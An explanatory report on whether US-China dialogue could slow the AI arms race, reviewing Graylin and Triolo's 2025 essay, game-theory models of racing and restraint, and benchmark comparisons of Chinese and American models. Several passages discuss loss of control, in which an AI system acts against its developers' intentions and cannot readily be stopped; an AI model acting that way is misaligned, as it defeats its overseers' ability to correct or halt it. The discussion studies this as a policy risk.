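# Can US-China dialogue or a peace plan slow the AI arms race?

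## What did the MIT Technology Review essay propose?

Most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies are in the United States and China. Although companies develop the technology, the two governments increasingly treat it as a contest between states, with economic strength and military power at stake. Many commentators call this an AI arms race, in which each country speeds up AI development mainly because it fears the other will get ahead. Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

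Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Data centres supply compute with specialised chips, and American companies such as Nvidia design the best ones. This gave Washington leverage, and since October 2022 it has used sweeping export controls to try to hold Chinese developers back. These US rules restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. While the controls have been in place, the two countries have also talked, sometimes through officials (Track 1) and sometimes through unofficial meetings of experts (Track 2).

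Graylin and Triolo (2025), in *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race*, argued that the contest harms both countries and proposed a programme for leaving it. MIT Technology Review (2025) published their opinion piece on 21 January; both are outside authors. They did not use the phrase "peace plan" to describe their proposal.

Alvin Wang Graylin is a technology executive who had run the China operations of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics firm. The Cipher Brief's *Alvin W. Graylin*, a 2026 profile, credits him with more than 35 years in AI, semiconductors and cybersecurity, and lists posts at Stanford, the Asia Society and the University of Washington. Paul Triolo was a partner at DGA Group, a global consulting firm, when he and Graylin answered questions by email for WIRED's *Why ‘Beating China’ in AI Brings Its Own Risks*, which appeared six days before the essay. Both men have built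 careers on business between the two economies, which export controls make harder. That is a reason to check their claims about the controls, though not to dismiss them. Triolo raised the same kind of doubt about their opponents, telling WIRED that venture capitalists and technology companies profit from "hyping the China threat".

The essay appeared around the time Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January. That same day, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model that many people took as proof that China had caught up. On 21 January, the American data company Scale AI ran an advertisement with the slogan "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Members of Congress were promoting a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The essay's claim that Chinese models achieve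 nearly equal results links to a news report about R1-Lite-Preview, an earlier version, which suggests that the essay was not a reaction to R1.

### The argument

The MIT Technology Review essay begins by claiming that the gap between leading US and Chinese models has "essentially disappeared", and that Chinese laboratories closed it with a small fraction of the compute available to their Western rivals. If that is right, having more chips no longer secures a lasting lead. Graylin himself later put the gap at two to three months. This weaker claim still supports his argument, because a lead that a rival can erase within months is hard to call a victory.

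The authors then turn to export controls, which they say have backfired by pushing China to make its own chips. They quote Gina Raimondo, the outgoing commerce secretary and a firm supporter of the controls, who had called holding China back a "fool's errand". Triolo was more careful in the WIRED interview, saying that the controls "have slowed China" but had also united the government's efforts to become self-reliant. The two statements can both be true if the controls delay China now and deprive the United States of its leverage later. The essay does not establish which effect is larger.

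The authors think the gravest threat is misuse of AI by non-state actors, such as criminals and extremists. They compare AI with nuclear weapons. A state holds back from attacking another because it expects retaliation, but an extremist group may not care. This argument would hold even if the United States had a lead of several years.

The essay's last step concerns how each government thinks about the other. Officials who see AI as a zero-sum game, in which one country's gain is always the other's loss, and who assume that a war over Taiwan is coming, will prepare for that war. The other side sees the preparations and draws its own conclusions, so the belief in a race helps to produce one. The argument is plausible, but a friendlier description of the contest will not change the plans of a government that really does intend to dominate the other.

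### The recommendations

The essay makes a series of recommendations to both governments, and Triolo gave WIRED five of them in almost the same words. The recommendations are broad, and readers must infer from the wording most of what each government would have to do.

- Both countries should stop viewing AI primarily as a military asset. Washington would have to narrow its export controls, since it justifies them largely by the military uses of AI. Beijing would have to show that its civilian AI companies stay out of the army's work, despite a policy, military-civil fusion, that encourages the two to share technology.
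- They should establish a robust dialogue on common standards for governing AI. An American administration would have to give its officials authority to negotiate with the country it is trying to beat. China would have to keep talking while the chip controls remain in force.
- They should support a global AI safety coalition. The United States would have to accept Chinese institutes and companies as members, including some that it has blacklisted. China would have to name a body that can speak for the government, and let foreign experts test Chinese models.
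- They should agree on shared standards for responsible use, and work together on tools that detect and counter misuse anywhere in the world. Companies in each country would need permission to pass reports of abuse to foreign competitors. Intelligence services would have to give up some software flaws that they would rather keep secret.
- Governments should offer incentives for academic and industrial collaboration across borders. For Washington this means easier visas and fewer limits on research with Chinese scientists; Graylin cited industry studies in which 47 per cent of top AI researchers either came from China or had studied there. For Beijing it means looser rules on data leaving the country.

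Beyond these five points, the essay calls on the two countries to identify and reduce AI threats together, which would require each to disclose some of its weaknesses to the other. Triolo told WIRED that a joint research effort modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would be more valuable than a Manhattan Project. Both governments would have to fund such a laboratory and admit each other's scientists.

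### Three meanings of "reducing the race"

People who favour talks with China often want different things from them, and the differences decide whether a given proposal could slow anything.

One aim is to prevent crises. The two countries would keep competing at full speed but try to stop an accident, or an attack by criminals, from turning into a confrontation between states. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* is one example. Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China and drafted the proposal with the help of an AI model called Astra, wants senior officials to meet every quarter in a neutral country, with working groups active between meetings. Their agenda would include nuclear command and control, biological risks, and notification of serious AI incidents. He says outright that the talks should not try to resolve the larger technological competition, so they could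 succeed completely even if both countries trained bigger models every month.

Another aim is to make AI systems safer while the competition continues, through better testing, common standards and shared safety research. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 40 US and Chinese policy and corporate documents to look for common ground for dialogue on these measures. Such safety work may delay a developer somewhat as a side effect.

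The most demanding aim is to slow or cap development itself. Deliberately slowing frontier AI development, whether alone or by agreement, is usually called pacing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. His tone is much tougher than Graylin and Triolo's. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, separate pacing from other aims because they judge that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss.

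The five recommendations that Triolo repeated to WIRED fall almost entirely under the two milder aims. Dialogue helps to prevent crises, while the safety coalition, shared standards and tools against misuse would make AI safer during the competition. None of the five involves either country training fewer or smaller models, so the two governments could carry out all of them without changing the pace of development. The authors seem to hope that governments that fear each other less will also hurry less. A CERN for AI could slow development more directly, but only if it replaced national projects. If the two countries built it in addition to their own projects, it might speed development up.

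### What the essay leaves out

Graylin and Triolo do not describe how one party could check that the other is keeping an agreement. This omission matters a great deal for a promise to keep civilian AI out of military work, which one side could break in secret. It hardly matters for an incident hotline, since a government gains little by staying silent.

The essay also proposes no specific limit on military AI. It asks governments to stop seeing AI "primarily" as a military asset but does not specify which weapons or uses they should give up, so a defence ministry could agree without cancelling anything.

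The most serious gap is that the authors explain why both countries would be better off if both cooperated, but not why a government that distrusts the other should go first, when it might find itself cooperating alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper that draws on international relations theory, offers one possible reason. It argues that American restraint serves American interests, because a rival that feared powerful US AI might start a preventive war, which would be extremely damaging to the United States. A distrustful state therefore has a selfish motive to hold back, but only if its rival can see the restraint and believes in it, which again requires verification.

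### Reception and later versions

Published replies that name the essay are hard to find. The trade site PYMNTS summarised Graylin and Triolo's argument on 6 February 2025 without responding to it, and other sites reposted the text. Most of the debate about the essay's claims does not mention it, so Salib, Bishop, and Gewirtz and Sheehan are better read as work on the same problem than as replies to the essay.

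American policy moved toward competition instead. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that the Trump administration subtitled its summer 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". China's framework, released shortly afterwards, called AI "a new focus of international competition".

Triolo restated the case in mid-2025 in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which cited the earlier essay. He mainly criticised compute governance, the idea that one can control AI by controlling the hardware. He argued that its supporters had first wanted to stop misuse of advanced AI in general, then turned it against a single country. He was also more specific about the danger. Many in Washington believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, will gain a lead large enough to impose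 its will on the other. Triolo warned that a government that believed this and thought it was losing, even mistakenly, might attack the other side's data centres. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where factories make the most advanced AI chips.

The essay made five proposals, several of them more specific than the January ones. The United States and China should create a bilateral mechanism to discuss AI and AGI, with confidence-building measures such as looser controls on chips for running models. Governments should revive the Bletchley Park process, the series of international AI safety meetings that Britain began in 2023, with the United States and China taking full part. Chinese companies should join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. Developers should publish their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run the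 models. A public education campaign should widen the discussion beyond a few laboratories and government departments.

The proposal to publish model weights is hard to reconcile with the original essay. If extremists and criminals are the gravest threat, publishing the weights of the most capable models gives those groups access along with honest researchers, and no government can reverse that. Triolo values openness because it lets each country see what the other has built, which is a real benefit, but he does not weigh it against the danger that he and Graylin put first. He does admit how uncertain Chinese participation was. No leading Chinese AI company attended a safety research meeting in Singapore that he praises, and he calls the Chinese government's position unclear.

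Graylin developed the economic side of the argument. His essay "Beyond Rivalry" appeared in a Stanford collection. The collection also includes a game-theory analysis of the race by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*. Graylin argued in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (June 2026) that the first laboratory to reach AGI will not capture the tens of trillions of dollars it is chasing.

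Graylin gave his fullest restatement for policymakers in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society in the spring of 2026. He says that AI has no finish line and that China is mostly running a different race, to spread good-enough AI through its economy. He asks Washington to narrow export controls to genuine military and mass-casualty threats, treat AI as a contest of innovation like the space race, and open channels on AI safety. He also concedes more than he did in the essay. He writes that export controls "serve legitimate national security purposes" and could gain time in a war, and he accepts that the Chinese state can direct private AI companies when it sees critical interests at stake. These concessions make his position more credible but weaken the claim that the controls simply backfire.

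That summer, he made more concrete proposals on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He wanted the two governments to set up hotlines so that neither mistakes a terrorist attack for an attack by the other, warn each other of security holes in banks and power grids, and stop laboratory machines from producing dangerous viruses. He also proposed a CERN for AI again, this time to reduce waste, since about a hundred laboratories are spending heavily to build nearly the same model.

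In his Asia Society essay, Graylin also tries to fill the gap about the first move. He argues that Washington has misread the structure of the contest. He says its officials assume a game in which competing hard is always the best choice. He sees a repeated game in which each side can watch the other, so it pays to open with cooperation and then match what the other side does. He calls the commercial contest a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers restraint if the other also shows it. He still treats the national security contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to defect whatever the other does.

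## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Graylin's distinction between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma matters for any peace plan because talks can achieve much more in a stag hunt. In both games, each country chooses whether to restrain its AI development or race. The result for each country depends on both choices, so each has four possible payoffs. T (temptation) is what a country gets by racing while its rival holds back. R (reward) is what each gets when both hold back. P (punishment) is what each gets when both race. S (sucker's payoff) is what a country gets by holding back alone.

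In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs rank T > R > P > S. The table uses 5, 3, 1 and 0 for these payoffs, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If American officials expect China to hold back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by also holding back or 5 by racing. If they expect China to race, it gets 0 by holding back or 1 by racing. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same payoffs. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Promises do not help, since a country that believes its rival's promise to hold back gains 2 by breaking its own.

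Alex Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore's business school, describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (2026). He writes that both countries "would be safer with restraint" but that each speeds up for fear of the other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula, in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Under this formula, a country that pauses alone loses security, so both cut safety work to the minimum. That conclusion follows mostly because the formula has no term for accidents, and so leaves out the danger a country faces from its own AI.

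### When racing is not tempting

In an August 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher objected to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma at all. The post concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every kind of mental work. Its author worries about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

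In the post's model, both countries score zero if neither builds superintelligence. A country that wins the race and keeps control gains W, and its rival loses the same amount. But the winner loses control with probability q, and then both countries suffer a disaster of size D. Racing against a rival that holds back is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative when q is above W/(W + D), so beyond that threshold a country does better to hold back if its rival does too. If the disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives a threshold of 50 per cent or more only if losing control is no worse than winning is good.

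Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, named for two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Let T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so that winning an unsafe race is worth less than mutual restraint. A country now prefers to hold back if it is sure its rival will, but still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race. If it puts the chance of reciprocation at one half, restraint averages 1.5 (half of 3 plus half of 0) and so does racing (half of 2 plus half of 1). If it thinks the chance is higher, restraint is better.

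The 50 per cent figure depends on these particular payoffs. If being left behind is a calamity, so that S is −3 instead of 0, a country needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that the other will hold back. In the LessWrong post's payoffs, a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. With an 11 per cent chance of losing control, the game is already a stag hunt, but each side must be about 90 per cent confident in the other before it holds back. If the risk is 20 per cent, about 44 per cent confidence is enough. So the post is right about which game this is, but when the risk is only just high enough to make it a stag hunt, it is almost as hard to escape as the prisoner's dilemma.

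Even so, dialogue is more useful if the race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, anything that makes each government more confident in the other could lead both to hold back, and that includes some of the modest steps that Graylin and Triolo recommend. Those steps would change nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because each country would race even if it trusted the other completely.

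*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a similar result by a different method. It finds that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. In its model, each of two countries chooses a normal or an accelerated programme, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents accidents, misuse and war. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt, which is a type of coordination game, when it is smaller.

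Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. Accelerating alone adds 2 to a country's expected prize. If the shared cost of an accident is 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If that cost rises to 3 and the two governments' characters stay the same, the payoffs become 5, 6, 3 and 1, which is a stag hunt.

Others agree with the LessWrong post. Katzke and Futerman (*The Manhattan Trap*, 2025) call a race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", their name for the stag hunt. They think the race is so dangerous that states would choose restraint if they could count on each other to do the same. Katja Grace has made the point for years, and wrote in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly".

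The race could also be a Deadlock, a game in which both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there is nothing to negotiate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game with this structure in each round. Two players who both developed unsafely earned 2 each, while two who both developed safely earned 1 each. Unsafe play also built up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players could expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players could expect 68 each before accounting for that risk. Mutual safety was therefore better only if the risk exceeded about 13 per cent. A government that thinks AI disasters are very unlikely may believe it is in a Deadlock, and would then see mutual restraint as giving up growth for nothing.

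The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the risk and the prize are, which game theory cannot determine. It also depends on what kind of AI people have in mind. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons. That fits Capri's view. An army that deploys better drones than its enemy gains an advantage without much danger of destroying itself, so it is tempted to cheat. Superintelligence is a better candidate for a stag hunt, since a failure could ruin the winner as well. But a frontier model can serve both purposes, and a government may not be able to restrain itself in one contest while racing in the other.

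### How suspicion can start a race

Two governments can end up racing even if both have stag-hunt payoffs. International relations scholars explain this with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Abraham and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, note that the problem is especially severe when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. The two are often hard to tell apart in AI. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker.

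Suppose both countries have the stag-hunt payoffs above, but American officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that China has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever they do. They put the chance of Chinese restraint at 40 per cent at most, below the 50 per cent they need to justify holding back, so they race. Chinese officials, who would have held back, see the American build-up and conclude that the United States would race whatever China did. They race too, and Washington takes this as proof that it was right. Each country gets 1 instead of 3, as in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both would have held back if they had expected the other to. The fact that both countries are racing is therefore poor evidence about which game they are in.

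Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, saw signs of this in Washington. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive lead. Mateusz warned that if the United States followed the advice, it might start the race it feared. The warning is reasonable, but Lovely's finding does not prove that China had no such plan, since a government that wanted a decisive lead would have good reasons to keep quiet about it.

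A country can also make the opposite mistake. If it holds back because it wrongly believes its rival also prefers mutual restraint, it gets its worst outcome, in which only the rival races. When only one government prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, the other will race regardless, and the first government's best response is to race too. A peace plan therefore needs both governments to fear losing control of AI enough to prefer mutual restraint, and each to know that the other does.

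### Repeated play and the speed of detection

Governments make AI policy year after year, so a country that cheats today may face retaliation later. This gives countries a reason to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country restrains itself until it catches the other cheating, then races forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Let d be the weight a country gives to the next period relative to the present one, and suppose cheating goes unnoticed for k periods.

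A country that keeps the agreement receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A cheat receives T for k periods and P in every period after that, worth (T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half. If d is 0.9, then d^6 is about 0.53 and d^7 is about 0.48, so restraint holds as long as each country can detect cheating within six periods. If the temptation T rises to 20 and nothing else changes, the right-hand side becomes 17/19, or about 0.895. Restraint then narrowly holds with a detection delay of one period, because d is 0.9, but fails with a delay of two, because d^2 is 0.81. The larger the prize for cheating, the faster detection must be. Anyone who believes AGI will give enormous power to whoever builds it first should therefore demand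 the strictest verification.

Patience also matters: if d falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the original payoffs allow only three periods of undetected cheating instead of six. Part of d is the chance that the contest will continue into the next period, and this is where AI fits the theory worst. Grim trigger works only because the cheat is punished later. If a few periods of secret racing could produce the decisive lead that many in Washington expect from AGI, the game would end before the punishment began. Whether AI can give anyone such a lead is disputed, but a government that believes it can will give less weight to threats of later retaliation.

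Abraham and colleagues model the race as a repeated game in which AGI may arrive in any round and end play. Until it does, the countries collect ordinary returns from the AI they already have. While AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, those returns matter most, and an agreement can last if mutual restraint yields more per round than mutual acceleration. As AGI becomes more likely, the final prize counts for more, and if that prize is large enough, the agreement weakens. This is an argument for negotiating early. But the requirement that restraint yield more per round is demanding, because companies usually accelerate in the hope of earning more before AGI arrives. If they are right, repeating the game does not make an agreement to hold back sustainable.

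The closest published counterpart to the detection condition is a model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable. When the risk is high, both firms always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

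They then let each firm hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats can use a longer one to build a lead its rival can't erase. At low risk, pacing fails however quickly cheating is detected, and at high risk it can survive any delay.

Faster safety research also helps. In one of their numerical examples, safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and pacing becomes possible once the measure of risk reaches 0.5. At nine-tenths of the maximum speed, with the same profit assumptions, that threshold falls to 0.1. Joint safety research, which seemed only a mild aim in Graylin and Triolo's plan, could therefore make an agreement to slow down easier to keep. It does not guarantee an agreement, because racing can remain stable too.

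Faster detection does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. Better monitoring then lets each firm wait until it sees the other stop, and if both wait, neither stops. A partial improvement in monitoring may therefore do harm, because monitoring has to be fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A treaty under which both countries slow down on the same date would avoid some of this problem, which is one advantage of a negotiated deal over unilateral slowdowns.

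### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first well-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the safety level the team chose. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

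A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0 for a team that does not care who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The teams decide only how many precautions to give up for speed, not whether to build AI.

The model gives a formula for the stable level of safety under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. The table applies these formulas to teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, which means the greatest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as giving up every precaution.

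| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in each row. The exception in the model is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. For two teams that know everyone's skill, halving enmity cuts the risk from 42 per cent to about 23 per cent.

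Surprisingly, the race in this model becomes more dangerous when teams know their positions. A team that doesn't know its position has no particular reason to gamble, but a leader that knows a rival is just behind has to cut safety to stay in front, and it cuts more as the gap shrinks. With maximum enmity and a gap of 0.2 between the top two teams, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Graylin and Triolo argue that a vanishing gap between American and Chinese AI models makes the race pointless. In this model, a vanishing gap also brings the danger to its maximum.

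This is not an argument against verification, because the harmful information in *Racing to the Precipice* is about who is ahead. Verification shows whether a rival is keeping a promise, and the model contains no promises. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Inspectors might still reveal who is ahead, so a well-designed scheme would confirm that a limit holds without showing exactly how strong each side is. The model also gives some support to a CERN for AI, if it merges existing projects instead of adding another.

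*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent model that distinguishes leaders from laggards. Two states each choose to pause or race toward superintelligence, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. Unlike the earlier model, this one allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

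The paper's formulas give three outcomes for two equally capable states when the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty about how capability turns into victory. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of victory, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each would pause only if it expected the other to pause. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced.

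The incentives change when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both sides pause, there is a range, from about 1.4 to 3.6 times the prize, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races anyway. The leader has little need to gamble, but gambling is the laggard's best chance of catching up. If the United States is ahead, China may therefore be harder to persuade, which fits Salib's view that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

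This model probably overstates the leader's willingness to pause, because a pause in the model means developing with full precautions, and someone still wins, usually the leader. A real moratorium would deny the leader the prize too, as the LessWrong post assumes.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, which would move the world toward a stable pause. They cite open letters, opinion polls (mostly American), and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. Much of this evidence comes from the West, and some of it has since weakened. Capri points out that in 2025 the US government replaced its AI Safety Institute with a body without "safety" in its name. As for China, the LessWrong post mentions a recent speech in which Xi Jinping referred to loss of control, though its author says they don't know how much weight the remark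 deserves.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players with two choices, but the real situation has more of both. A government can keep developing AI quickly while spending more on safety, or give up one dangerous use and keep the rest. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third option of this kind would be rational in some circumstances. Most of the recommendations in Graylin and Triolo's plan also fall between racing and pausing, so we can't use a model with only those two choices to judge whether they would work.

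Companies are a more serious omission. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their firms' choices, but Capri thinks competition in Silicon Valley drives much of the race. If each large laboratory is a separate player, the five-team column of the table may fit better than the two-team column. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would then have to restrain companies that were racing each other before either government took much interest.

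In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, quotes the exchange. The two executives' answers suggest a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a player in a stag hunt holds back when it is sure the others will. But an executive who planned to cheat would have good reason to give the same answer.

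The US and Chinese governments can each fine their own country's AI laboratories for breaking a limit, and a large enough fine removes the incentive to break it. Neither can fine the other country's laboratories, so domestic races are easier to stop than the international one, provided that each government wants to stop its domestic race.

Domestic politics makes that less certain. Roussel and colleagues describe "nested games", in which politicians compete for office at home while their country competes abroad. An American president faces an election every four years and may care little about benefits that arrive after the next one. In the repeated game, this lowers d, so an agreement needs faster detection to survive. Rivals will also wonder whether the next president will keep the last one's promises, and in a stag hunt such doubts alone can restart the race.

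Other countries could make mutual restraint harder or easier. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by pointing to how concentrated computing power and talent are, but they expect a moratorium to become harder as more countries gain the ability to build superintelligence. If a third country raced while the United States and China held back, those two would gain less from their restraint. Capri hopes that middle powers such as Britain, Japan and Canada will build the common rules and shared evaluation systems that the United States and China have not. If Washington and Beijing both trusted those evaluations, each could have some of the confidence in the other that cooperation in a stag hunt requires. But Capri doubts that the middle powers can start out neutral, because their alliances and mistrust of Beijing lead them to work with Silicon Valley first.

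## Can either country win the race?

In the game-theory models, the best strategy depends on the size of the gap between the two countries and how much the winner stands to gain. In January 2025, Graylin and Triolo wrote that the gap had all but vanished, that Chinese laboratories got similar results with far less compute, and that nobody could win.

### How far behind is China?

The claim about the gap was too strong at the time. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) judged that the best Chinese model was still a generation behind.

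The claim about compute has held up better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index of capability. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, and Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, score within a point of each other on this index. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2 with about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and that xAI used more than a hundred times as much for Grok 4. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, and a company that trains its model later can use methods that others have already worked out.

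In May 2026, Epoch reported that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in an earlier edition of the report. These figures only approximate the gap between China and the United States. Most of the best open models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI and Google have published open ones. Comparing Chinese and American models directly gives a slightly larger gap. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The margins of error are too wide for the exact number of months to mean much.

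In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It warned that the result applies only to cyber tasks and does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

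Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones can differ by half a year depending on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method borrowed from school examinations, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty and predicts the chance of success from the difference between them. By this measure, V4 Pro was about as able as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked comparable to models only two months old.

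| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The Chinese model nearly matches GPT-5.5 on public tests but falls far behind on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, whose questions are not public. Developers can train on public questions, accidentally or deliberately. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results. The data in *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, also indicate that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

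Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the claim that the gap had closed. Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), reported that K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome. The best American models used about 20 of them to run code of their own choosing, while K3 could not do this with any. Both reports can be right, because a model can be better at building websites than at exploiting software flaws.

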